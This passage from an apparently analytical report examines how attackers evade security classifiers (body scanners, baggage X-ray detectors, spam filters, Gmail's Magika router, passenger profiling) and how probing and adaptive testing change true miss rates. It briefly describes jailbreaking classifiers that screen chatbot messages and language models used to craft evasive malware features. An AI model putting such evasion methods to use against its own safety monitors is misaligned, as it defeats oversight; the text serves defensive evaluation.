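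Suppose that of 100 violations, 10 start below 60, 50 between 60 and 78, and 40 at 79 or above. The laboratory miss rate is 10 percent and the true miss rate is 60 percent. An operator who knows the costs can lower the threshold to 41. The smugglers who start at 60 or above would then need to take off at least 20 points, so they give up and the classifier catches all 90 of them.

| | Misses among 100 violations | False alarms among 10,000 harmless cases |
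|---|---|---|
| Threshold 60, nobody adapts | 10 | 200 |
| Threshold 60, smugglers adapt | 60 | 200 |
| Threshold 41, smugglers adapt | 10 | 1,500 |

The last column assumes that 200 harmless people score 60 or more and another 1,300 score between 41 and 59. Because the smugglers adapt, those 1,300 people are either searched or have to go to some trouble to score lower. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which people who plainly qualify must make an extra effort because the threshold has moved to stop others from gaming it.

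Real evasion costs are less regular than $50 a point. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network, and noted that a spammer can't easily remove a malware link because the message would then have no purpose. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the costs was somewhat wrong. They prove that an efficient algorithm can find a classifier close to the best possible when costs have a fairly common form, but that even approximating the best one is computationally intractable in general when costs are arbitrary.

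The game also assumes that the smuggler knows the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops that assumption and has people estimate the classifier from whatever examples they can observe. Uncertainty makes evasion less attractive. For example, a smuggler with a score of 75 might need to spend $800 to take off 16 points. If the smuggler knows the rule, this is worthwhile because avoiding a flag is worth $1,000. If the smuggler thinks the change would only cut the chance of a flag from 90 to 40 percent, it is worth $500, and the smuggler won't bother. Secrecy therefore gives some protection, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider it a robust solution, because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rule by trial.

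The evaluator is also uncertain about the attacker's gains and costs. Most game-theoretic work assumes that each side knows the other's, but Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, call this unrealistic in security. In their method, the defender assigns probability distributions to the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs, draws from them many times, and works out the attacker's best move for each draw. If the gain is equally likely to be $500, $1,000 or $2,000, a fully informed smuggler with a score of 75 has a two-thirds probability of evading. Averaging these probabilities over all violations gives an estimate of *q*. The estimate is only as good as the guesses behind it, but it makes them explicit, whereas an evaluator who reports the laboratory miss rate as the true one is in effect guessing that *q* is zero.

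### Altering what the classifier reads

The most direct way to evade a classifier is to change the features that raise the score. Naveiro and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who learn that very large transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

The best-documented case in physical screening is the Rapiscan Secure 1000, a body scanner that US airports used from 2009 to 2013. It produced an image from X-rays that bounce off the body, and an operator rather than an algorithm decided whether the image showed an anomaly. Mowery, Wustrow and colleagues (2014), in *Security Analysis of a Full-Body Scanner*, bought an unused surplus unit on eBay and tested it against two kinds of attacker. The naive attacker made no allowance for the scanner, and guns, knives and blocks of explosives carried on the front or back of the body were visible to the operator. The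 adaptive attacker, who knew how the scanner worked and could run test scans and adjust, got firearms, knives, simulated plastic explosives and detonators past it.

Sandia National Laboratories tested a prototype for the US government in 1991, apparently considering only naive attackers, who don't adapt to the scanner. Mowery and colleagues' results for such attackers broadly agree with Sandia's, so the 1991 test seems to have been accurate for them. But the TSA had publicly announced that it used the machine, so attackers could know to expect it. They could also evade it without owning one. Other researchers had already proposed methods based only on published information, and Mowery and colleagues confirmed that several were viable. Practising on the machine mainly made an attack more likely to work the first time.

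These experiments can't give a value for *m*₁, because they showed that evasion was possible but didn't measure how often a smuggler would have succeeded at an airport. Many of the attacks also don't directly apply to today's airport scanners, which use millimetre waves.

Detectors that look for prohibited items in X-ray images of bags have a similar weakness. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, used a computer to design small objects that cause errors in these detectors when packed in the same bag as a prohibited item but not covering it. They made 16 of the objects, scanned bags on a commercial machine, and ran 80 of the resulting images through detectors they had trained themselves. They measured performance with mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines the share of items found with the share of detections that are correct.

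| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91 | 95 |
| Objects in the best positions found | 33 | 25 |
| Same positions, slightly shifted and rotated | 51 | 57 |
| Objects placed at random | 76 | 76 |

The drop from 91 to 33 depends on the objects staying where the attacker put them. Bags get jostled on the way to a scanner, so the rows with shifted or random placement may be closer to what a real attacker would achieve.

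These scores are not miss rates. Liu and colleagues mostly studied attacks that succeed if the detector gives an item any wrong label. If it labels a folding knife as scissors, the score falls, but an officer might still open the bag. In a separate digital test, they designed the objects to stop the detector from reporting items at all. The score fell less, to 39 instead of 23, but the detector missed more items (1,632 instead of 1,274). An evaluator who looked only at the score would therefore rank the more dangerous attack as the weaker one.

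The team also couldn't test the scanner manufacturer's own detection software, which is a trade secret. The result therefore shows that this type of detector is vulnerable, but not how an airport's installed system would perform. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), a paper on a new baggage detector, still cites X-Adv for the claim that state-of-the-art detectors are vulnerable to carefully designed objects. As a defence, Liu and colleagues trained a detector on examples of their own attack. Its score under attack in digital tests rose from 23 to 53, with almost no loss on ordinary images. That is still well short of the 73 it scored when nobody attacked, and an attacker could design new objects against the retrained detector.

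### Imitating harmless cases

An attacker can also keep the suspicious features and add harmless ones. Many spam filters give each word a weight, positive if it is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail, and flag a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. A spammer can evade such a filter by adding enough words with negative weights to bring the total below the threshold.

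Biggio and colleagues tested eight spam filters on 10,000 real emails, with an attacker who knew every weight and could add words typical of legitimate email or disguise words that indicated spam. Without an attack, the filters performed about equally well. All of them got worse as the attacker changed more words, and after 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter, they caught no spam at any threshold that kept the false alarm rate to 10 percent or less.

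An attacker with less knowledge would need more changes, so 30 to 50 changes is a low estimate. But spammers can easily add words, and the recipient may not mind them. Adding harmless features to a suitcase is harder because space is limited and the added items must look ordinary to both the officer and the software.

Imitation is also hard to counter by moving the threshold, because the more closely a violation resembles harmless cases, the more of those cases the operator must flag to catch it.

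### Sending somebody else, or going another way

If a classifier considers who is travelling, a smuggling group can send someone whose record gives no cause for suspicion. The goods still pass through the screen, so if the smuggling succeeds, it counts as a miss for the classifier.

Online, the equivalent is to act through somebody else's account. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The first checks for automated activity, the second for accounts or permissions that the user didn't obtain legitimately, and the third for behaviour unlike a normal user's. Only the fourth examines the content of a post. Most malicious activity comes from fake or compromised accounts, but attackers also use stolen access tokens or fake advertiser accounts, and a test of the content classifier alone would cover none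 of these methods.

Using another channel affects the figures differently, because the violation is never screened. Suppose a scanner misses 10 percent of violations, and 60 of 100 smugglers switch to a lane without a scanner. Of the remaining 40, the scanner catches 36 and misses four. Its true miss rate is still 10 percent, but 64 of the 100 smugglers now get through instead of ten. Because of the gaps in coverage at US land borders and in the New York subway trial, scanners in either place could have a very low miss rate even if most of the contraband went around them.

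### Attacking a component in front of the detector

An input usually passes through other steps before it reaches a detector, and the detector can only catch what those steps leave in a usable form. Apruzzese and colleagues mention an attack on the step that resizes images for an object-recognition model. The resizing turned the attacker's image into a different one, which the model labelled correctly.

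*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies a weakness of this kind in Gmail. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would take too much computation, so Gmail first checks for known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. One of the components that identifies the type is Magika, an open-source neural network from Google. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its size. If it mistakes a PDF for another type, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

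The production version of Magika was identical to the public one, so Nasr and colleagues could compute which bytes mattered most to its classification. When they ignored whether the altered file would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90 percent of the time. When they required files of seven common types to keep working, they had to change 13 bytes to reach 90 percent, and with more changes they fooled it every time.

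That 90 percent is the router's failure rate, not Gmail's. Google has not published the scanners' miss rates, so the ones used here are invented. If the specialist scanner misses 2 percent of the malware it receives and the wrong scanner misses 95 percent, then misrouting nine files in ten gives an overall miss rate of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 2, or about 86 percent. If the wrong scanner still caught half of the malware, the overall miss rate would be about 45 percent.

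With Google's permission, Nasr and colleagues got a malicious PDF through Gmail to an account of their own. Popular antivirus products already failed to detect the file, and the researchers had to send it in a form that some recipients' computers might not open. This proof of concept shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

The simplest defence tested was to keep the production model private and publish a retrained copy. An attacker who changed ten bytes to fool one copy also fooled the other 35 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for an attacker who worked on the target model directly. But attackers could regain most of the lost success rate by training several copies of their own and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Training the model on examples of the attack helped against small changes, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary files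 from 99 to 97 percent, and to below 90 percent when the training covered changes of up to 15 bytes.

The defence that Google adopted scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the model. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes evaded this version only 20 percent of the time. The earlier attack succeeded 90 percent of the time with 13 bytes, but the two results aren't directly comparable, because the first attacker had the exact production model and the second had neither the model nor the key. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could still defeat the new version. As long as the key stays secret, the defence removes the advantage that the open-source release had given attackers.

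### Do real attackers use these methods?

The attacks on Magika and the baggage detectors rely on gradients, calculations that show which small changes to an input will move the classifier's output the most. Security researchers have published thousands of papers on attacks of this kind. Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom work in industry, argue that real attackers rarely use them, because easier methods work.

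One study's main evidence comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake web pages that trick people into giving up passwords. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector. The tricks were crude, such as blurred or cropped logos and company names in an unusual style. Nothing suggested that anybody had computed a gradient, though the researchers concede that they can't rule it out, because it is hard to tell from a page how it was made.

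A bigger problem with this evidence is that the sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A successful gradient attack would ideally produce a page that the detector clears with confidence. That page would be missing from the sample, just as a gun that gets through a checkpoint undetected is missing from the checkpoint's records. So although the study is good evidence that crude evasion is common, it is much weaker evidence that sophisticated evasion is rare.

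Apruzzese and colleagues also make arguments that don't depend on the sample: attackers often can't see the model or its output, and somebody whom Facebook blocks typically can't tell which of the four layers blocked them. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) likewise calls attacks with full knowledge unrealistic against most deployed systems, since their owners guard the parameters closely. Attacks that need less knowledge also have limits. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found that leading methods of altering images tend to do well at surviving compression, escaping automatic detection or passing human inspection, but at the expense of the other two. Their own method improves this trade-off, so the obstacle may not last.

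Nasr and colleagues accept that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients against a production system. They argue that Magika was an exception, because hiding malware from a specialist scanner takes a lot of work, while fooling Magika, the router, took a few bytes and a standard technique. They seem right about the difference in effort, at least for somebody who already has the expertise. But researchers at Google found the weakness, and they report no sign that criminals had used it.

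Both sides largely agree about what attackers have done so far, but disagree about how reassuring that is. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asks why his team should prioritise these attacks when so many ordinary ones already get through. That is a sensible way for a company to decide what to fix next, but it is less reassuring to someone estimating a miss rate. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, an attacker picks the easiest change that works, so as long as blurring a logo works, hardly anyone will compute a gradient, even if the gradient attack would succeed every time. If the operator then fixes the problem with blurred logos, attackers will turn to the next easiest method, and the old records contain almost no information about how well it works.

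## How probing reveals what gets flagged, and what it costs the prober

An attacker whose usual method stops working can look for another by probing, which means submitting cases to see which the classifier flags. The operator can keep the features, the scores and the threshold secret, but can't easily search somebody's bag without the owner noticing.

Each response reveals a little about the rule. Suppose the threshold could be any of 100 values, and a prober can submit cases whose scores they know. A flag shows that the threshold is no higher than that score, and a clearance shows that it is higher. If the prober always picks the middle of the remaining range, each response roughly halves the possibilities, so seven responses are enough to find the threshold (2⁷ = 128). Real probers rarely know the scores, and real classifiers combine many features, so probing usually takes longer. But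 most attackers only need one case that the classifier clears, and some confidence that it will clear the same case again, rather than the whole rule.

How much a prober risks depends partly on what the classifier screens. People learn little about whether a scanner flags guns unless they carry one and risk arrest. But if a system scores the traveller rather than the luggage, a person can find out whether it flags them while carrying nothing illegal.

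### Profiling airline passengers

In 1999, the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed such a system, the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which compared passengers' ticket purchases with a secret profile. According to outside accounts, it flagged up to 8 percent of passengers, a few of them at random. After September 2001, staff might question flagged passengers, send them to a separate line or unpack their carry-on bags.

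In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that this visible treatment defeated the purpose of a secret profile. A terrorist group could send its members on ordinary flights, see whom CAPS flagged, and give the real mission to someone it had repeatedly failed to flag.

Their model has two levels of screening. A thorough search catches an armed attacker 75 percent of the time and standard screening 25 percent, values that they chose arbitrarily. If *s* is the chance that the attacker gets a thorough search, then

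chance of catching the attacker = 0.75 × *s* + 0.25 × (1 − *s*) = 0.25 + 0.5 × *s*.

Staff have time to search 8 percent of passengers thoroughly. If they choose all of them at random, *s* is 0.08 and they catch 29 percent of attackers. Under CAPS, staff choose 6 percent of passengers by profile and 2 percent at random. An attacker who is certain to pass the profile faces only the random searches, so *s* is 0.02 and staff catch 26 percent. The gap is three percentage points, although the paper gives it as four.

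The comparison looks different for attackers who haven't probed. Suppose the profile flags 60 percent of them.

| How staff choose the 8 percent | Caught, if the attacker hasn't probed | Caught, if the attacker is known to pass the profile |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| 6 percent by profile, 2 percent at random | 56 percent | 26 percent |

With these figures, profiling catches more attackers overall unless over 90 percent of them have probed and passed. Chakrabarti and Strauss's claim that a system like CAPS is bound to be less secure than random selection is therefore too strong. For someone measuring the error rate, the drop from 56 to 26 percent matters more than the three-point gap. A test with people who hadn't probed would show a miss rate of 44 percent, but the miss rate for attackers who had probed would be 74 percent.

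One unflagged flight doesn't prove that a person will always pass, because CAPS compared passengers with the others on the same flight. Chakrabarti and Strauss used a simulation to see how many probes a group would need. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of probe count and score assumptions, with normally distributed scores and 75 other passengers on every probing flight. The results were nearly the same whether terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30, or terrorists averaged 70 and other passengers 20. Once a group required four unflagged probes before an attack, profiling caught fewer attackers than random selection did, and at six probes the profile contributed nothing.

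The simulation lets the group keep recruiting, with no limit on recruits, until it finds somebody who passes. With the sharper profile, only about one recruit in six would score low enough to stay out of the top 6 percent on a typical flight, so a small group might run out of people. The simulation also assumes that members' scores are independent of one another and that the profile doesn't change between the probes and the attack.

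### When a probe puts the attacker off

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that probing can also discourage attackers. In their model, an attacker has a deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the attacker will proceed.

Their example is a lone attacker who needs at least a 25 percent chance. Standard screening stops this attacker 20 percent of the time and a thorough search 85 percent. The profile has a 60 percent chance of flagging the attacker, and nobody is chosen at random. Without probing, the chance of success is

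0.6 × 15 percent + 0.4 × 80 percent = 41 percent,

which is above 25, so the attacker goes ahead. An attacker who probes first has a 60 percent chance of getting flagged. The chance of success is then only 15 percent, and the attacker gives up. Otherwise the attacker goes ahead and succeeds 80 percent of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.4 × 80, or 32 percent, so probing has made a successful attack less likely.

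This result depends heavily on the attacker having no replacement. If a group has two members whom the profile scores independently, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them passes, and the group succeeds 51 percent of the time. Even if the scores aren't fully independent, probing is worthwhile as long as the second member has more than about a 19 percent chance of passing after the first has been flagged. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that terrorist groups have an endless supply of unconnected members, since intelligence services may recognise links between them.

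Whether profiling is worse than random selection also depends on the size of the attacker's group. With Martonosi and Barnett's detection rates, a random search of 8 percent of passengers would let an attacker through 75 percent of the time. Under profiling, a lone attacker who probes would get through 32 percent of the time. A group does better under profiling than under random selection only if it has six or more independent members to try.

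The other crucial assumption is the deterrence threshold. For a lone attacker and the same detection rates, the results are:

| Chance of success the attacker requires | Success rate without probing | Success rate with probing |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 percent | 41 percent | 41 percent |
| Above 15 and up to 41 percent | 41 percent | 32 percent |
| Above 41 and up to 80 percent | 0 | 32 percent |
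| Above 80 percent | 0 | 0 |

A cautious attacker who requires a 50 percent chance of success would not attack without probing, but a successful probe would reassure them enough to go ahead. Later in the paper, Martonosi and Barnett treat the required chance as equally likely to fall anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. With that range, probing would raise the average success rate in their example from 13 to 32 percent. They are right that probing can sometimes prevent an attack, but they chose an example that favours this point.

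The September 11 hijackers made trial flights. CAPS still flagged six of the 19 on the day of the attacks, and security staff stopped none of them. Martonosi and Barnett suggest that the hijackers had learned from the trial flights that extra screening, which was weak at the time, posed no threat to their plans. The case is good evidence that attackers probe, but not that they choose who carries out an attack based on who gets flagged.

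Deterrence can also raise the miss rate while reducing the number of attackers who succeed. If none of 100 lone attackers like the one in the example probes, all 100 attack and 41 get through, a true miss rate of 41 percent. If they all probe, 60 give up, 40 attack and 32 get through, a true miss rate of 80 percent. An agency that looked only at the miss rate would conclude that its screening had become less useful.

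Both papers recommend improving the screening that everybody gets, which nobody can avoid by finding out who gets searched. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, raising the detection rate of standard screening from 25 to 40 percent would raise the share of attackers caught under random selection from 29 to 43 percent. Martonosi and Barnett also account for deterrence. In their later calculation, an attacker has a 20 percent chance of being deterred and a 65 percent chance of succeeding if he goes ahead, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 52 percent. Improving screening by five percentage points lowers the success rate to 60 percent and raises the chance of deterrence to 30 percent. The overall chance then falls by 10 points to 42 percent, twice the improvement in screening. They describe their inputs as "mildly educated" guesses, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

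### How many queries it takes to evade software

A terrorist group can take only a limited number of flights to test airport screening, but a program can send thousands of emails to test a spam filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries, or cases submitted to the classifier, an attacker would need. Their attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and wants to get the spam through with as few changes as possible. The attacker can send variations to a test account but sees only which ones arrive.

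For linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature, they proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features. Doubling the number of features multiplies the queries by a roughly fixed factor, whereas exponential growth would square them. The guarantee is weaker when each feature is either present or absent, as with words, because the attacker may make twice as many changes as necessary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the polynomial result to classifiers whose flagged or cleared cases form a convex region, meaning that any blend of two cases in the region also lies in it. The attacker can find a small change that evades the classifier without learning the region's whole boundary.

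A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek tested two types of filter, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, against attackers who used different word lists. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, and the longest took almost 6.5 million. In over half of the runs, the attacker found a message that needed at most 17 percent more changes than the minimum. But 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other failed at the first step, because swapping words in the body of the message never revealed a word that affected the verdict. These counts may overstate the difficulty, since Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse rather than to use few queries.

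Some rules are far harder to probe. If a classifier cleared only two exact messages, an attacker who knew one could find the other only by luck or an enormous search. But such a filter would be useless for ordinary email. Lowd and Meek left open how well probing works when a classifier's answers are noisy or its operator retrains it often.

### Practising on a copy

An attacker can save queries by training a substitute model on the classifier's responses. Experiments on the substitute use almost no resources and don't appear in the operator's logs.

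Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, gave a simulated attacker 1,000 probes against classifiers trained on ten datasets, including spam, network intrusions and tests that tell humans from bots. The attacker knew which features the classifier used but not how it worked. When the attacker trained a substitute classifier and used it to check new cases, the real classifier cleared 91.2 percent of them on average. A simpler attack, which made small variations on cases the classifier had already cleared, succeeded 97.7 percent of the time.

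The attack could succeed even with an inaccurate substitute. On one dataset, the substitute classified only 42 percent of the original cases correctly, yet 99 percent of the cases the attacker prepared with it got through. The type of classifier mattered more than the substitute's accuracy. On the spam data, a linear classifier let through 93 percent of cases from the simpler attack and 71 percent from the attack with a substitute, while a decision tree let through only 8 and 11 percent.

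These percentages probably overstate the danger, because Sethi and colleagues counted every cleared case as a success without checking whether it would still work as a violation. For example, a message that closely resembles legitimate email may get past a spam filter because it is no longer spam.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, addressed this problem by allowing only changes that should leave malware working. They used a substitute detector to train a program to decide how to alter a malicious Android app and when to submit it to the real detector, which returned only a verdict. The program evaded seven detectors 78.8 percent of the time on average and needed fewer queries than earlier methods. Using the learned strategy on a new detector worked much better than reusing apps that had fooled the substitute. An attacker can therefore do most of the learning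 beforehand and reuse the strategy against many targets.

Language models can also do part of this work. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025) used one model to propose changes to a malicious app's features and another to judge whether the result looked harmless. This method evaded real detectors up to 97 percent of the time, after an average of three attempts per app. The attempts were exchanges between the two language models, and the detector received only the final version, so a defender would have no series of failed attempts to notice. However, they altered lists of features rather than working apps, and an attacker would still have to build an app to match each list.

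Attackers can sometimes succeed without querying the target at all. In an attack on a shopping-style recommendation system, *Visual Inception* (2026) reports a success rate of 71.3 percent using substitutes for the target and no queries, compared with 58.3 percent for an attack that used 1,000 queries. The two figures come from separate test procedures, so the size of the difference means little. But the first figure shows that limiting queries can't stop every attacker who has a good substitute.

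### Why a flagged query costs more than an unflagged one

Querying the target can cost an attacker very little money. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes an attack on commercial AI models that interpret images. The attack used 121 queries per image, which cost 15 to 21 cents, and succeeded on 70 to 97 percent of images, depending on the model. An earlier method succeeded on at most 1 percent with the same number of queries. These models weren't security screens, and their owners sell access to anyone who pays, so the attacker had no reason to fear getting caught.

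Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that in security the main cost comes from flagged queries, which can lead to a suspended account or a human investigation. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = (all queries × basic cost per query) + (flagged queries × extra cost per flag).

Established attacks on image classifiers had at least half of their queries flagged, and one had 84 percent flagged. The attacks' developers had tried to minimise the total number of queries, which isn't the same as minimising the consequences for the prober.

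Repeatedly halving the range finds a threshold with 100 possible values in seven queries, three or four of which the classifier flags. A prober who starts with a safe case and moves up one step at a time may need 100 queries, but stops at the first flag. If each query costs one cent and each flag means buying a new account for $20, halving costs about $70 and going step by step costs at most $21. If a new account costs only ten cents, halving is usually cheaper.

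Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to reduce the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial detector of nude images, they needed 79 flagged queries instead of 172. Some of the reductions required far more unflagged queries. One attack cut flagged queries by less than half but used at least 350 times as many unflagged ones, which would be worthwhile only if a flagged query were roughly a thousand times as bad for the attacker as an ordinary one.

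Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that unflagged queries also have a cost. On the social network X, for example, an account can post 2,400 times a day but faces suspension after about five to ten violations. An attack in which half of the posts were flagged would lose its account after about 20 posts. An attack designed only to avoid flags might make a million unflagged posts for every 100 flagged ones. The flags would use up ten accounts, while the daily posting limit would use up about 400. By balancing the two costs, they reduced the total by up to 40 percent in some settings.

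Even the improved attacks may be too conspicuous. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on classifiers that screen messages to chatbots. The attack needed 660,000 to 800,000 queries and cost only $210 to $330, but it produced so many flags that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned.

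Repeated attempts can also distort the miss rate. Suppose someone submits 172 versions of a banned image, all of which the classifier flags, and then a version that gets through. The log would contain 172 catches and one miss, so the miss rate per image would be 0.6 percent, even though the only person who tried to evade the classifier succeeded. Evaluators should therefore count attackers as well as cases wherever the records let them link attempts by the same person.

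### What the defences cost

With random selection, people can still learn whether they fit a profile, but those who don't fit it might be searched anyway. Random selection also gives the operator some data on people the profile would have cleared, but it leaves fewer searches for the people who look most suspicious. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, choosing everyone to search at random raises the share of successful probers caught from 26 to 29 percent. If the profile flags 60 percent of other attackers, though, the share of other attackers caught falls from 56 to 29 percent.

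An operator can also combine the two by giving everyone some chance of a thorough search and riskier passengers a higher one. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) developed a way to set these probabilities as part of a project with the TSA. They assume that the attacker knows how likely each category of passenger is to get each kind of search, but not which search a particular passenger will get. The operator chooses probabilities that limit the damage from the attacker's best option. In simulated games, varying the screening by both risk level and flight gave better results than varying it by risk level alone or treating everyone the same.

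Finding the best probabilities is computationally hard in general, though a faster method matched the theoretical best in the team's tests. A bigger practical difficulty is that the screener must know how likely an attacker is to belong to each risk level. A group that probes and then sends its lowest-risk member would make that estimate wrong.

An online service can make probing harder by returning only a verdict, since attackers who see a classifier's scores are generally stronger than those who see only its decisions, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). But honest customers then can't tell a borderline case from an obvious one. Hiding the scores also isn't enough by itself, because the attack on Android detectors by McFadden and colleagues needed only verdicts. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a defence for classifiers that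 do return scores.

Hiding the verdict would help more, but is often impractical. Before September 2001, CAPS flags affected only checked bags, so flagged passengers were less likely to notice than if staff had unpacked their carry-on bags at the checkpoint. An email provider can discard spam without telling the sender, but a spammer who also owns the receiving account can see what arrives. Discarding mail silently also hurts harmless senders, who can't complain about a blocked message if they don't know it was blocked, so the provider will find fewer of its false alarms.

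Delaying each answer helps most against attackers who need many answers in sequence. If each answer took a day, an attacker who needed seven would finish in a week, while one who needed 9,000 would take almost 25 years. Attackers can shorten the wait by submitting many cases at once, as long as no case depends on the answer to an earlier one. At a physical checkpoint, delaying the response would mean letting a flagged person through.

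Online services can also limit repeated queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that seem to lead up to an attack. Many later systems reject a query that closely resembles an earlier one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one such system reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as zero, and that another forced an attacker to use up to 65 accounts to copy a single model.

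Those results came from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Feng (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, first used queries to learn how a system judged similarity, then kept later queries different enough to avoid rejection. This raised the attacks' success rate from almost 0 to almost 100 percent on several datasets. In malware detection, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attackers evaded earlier defences of this type more than 60 percent of the time in most cases, but evaded a new one at most about 18 percent of the time. Because adapted attacks have defeated defences that had seemed effective, 18 percent is best read as the success rate of the attacks tried so far.

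Limits on similar queries also create false alarms because, as *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes, harmless queries can resemble each other. A company that sends thousands of nearly identical invoices, for example, might look like somebody testing small changes to a malicious attachment. Loosening the similarity rule would avoid flagging the company, but it would also let a prober make smaller changes between attempts.

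## Testing a classifier against attackers who adapt

Feng got past the defences against repeated queries by designing attacks specifically for each one. To measure a laboratory miss rate that still holds once attackers adapt, an evaluator has to design attacks for the classifier being tested. The standard method of testing a classifier omits this step.

### What cross-validation assumes

The standard way to test a classifier is cross-validation. Developers divide their labelled cases into ten parts, for example, train the classifier on nine, count its errors on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been tested once. The average error rate is a reasonable estimate for future cases that resemble the labelled ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different.

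In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) give the example of image spam. In 2006, spammers began putting their text into pictures to evade filters that read only text. Filter designers added software that reads text in pictures, so spammers distorted the pictures, and researchers then trained classifiers on visual features instead. At each stage, cross-validation on the latest spam would have measured how well a filter handled a trick that spammers were about to change. Image spam later declined, but it isn't clear that the filters were responsible, since pictures also cost spammers more to make and send.

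A larger test set of the same kind can still miss failures that an attacker could find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure. An attacker searching for it may need far fewer tries.

### Building the test

The evaluator starts with the description of the attacker (goal, knowledge and capability) and adds a budget. The budget can be a number of changed words, queries, flagged queries or dollars, as long as it limits something real attackers must also limit. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The operator may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

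The testers then study this classifier and design attacks against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the stated limits on the attacker. By this definition, a fixed set of cases is never an adaptive test, however difficult the cases are. If the operator changes the classifier after the test, the testers have to design new attacks.

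Next, the testers raise the budget step by step from zero and plot the miss rate at each step. At zero, the plot shows the ordinary laboratory miss rate. They also plot the false alarm rate, because a classifier that flags everything misses nothing at any budget. A false alarm rate without a miss rate is also incomplete. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019) tested X-ray firearm detectors on a specially made adversarial dataset, but their summary gives a false alarm rate as low as 5 percent and no miss rate for that dataset.

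Biggio and colleagues worked through such a test for a network intrusion detector, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. Their attacker knew the detector's features and classifier type but couldn't see its training data. The attacker could add packets to the traffic the detector learned from, and these resembled a planned intrusion without carrying one out. The attacker's budget was the share of the training data it supplied, which the testers raised from zero to 50 percent. They started with 20,000 normal packets for training, and tested the detector on another 20,000 normal packets and 205 malicious ones.

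They compared two settings of the detector. With no attack, the first setting caught slightly more intrusions at low false alarm rates, so a designer who relied on cross-validation would have chosen it. Once the attacker supplied about 1 percent of the training data, or some 200 packets, the first setting did worse than the second. The second setting's performance barely changed until the attacker's share passed 30 percent.

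The eight spam filters that Biggio and colleagues tested were also about equally good without an attack, but one performed clearly better than the rest under attack, however many words the attacker could change. Unlike in most such tests, the curve here shows the true worst case for that attacker. The filters simply add up word weights, so the testers could calculate the best possible attack for each number of changed words. For a neural network, finding the best possible attack is usually intractable, so testers have to search for a good one, and a poor search makes the classifier look better than it is.

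### Published defences that failed

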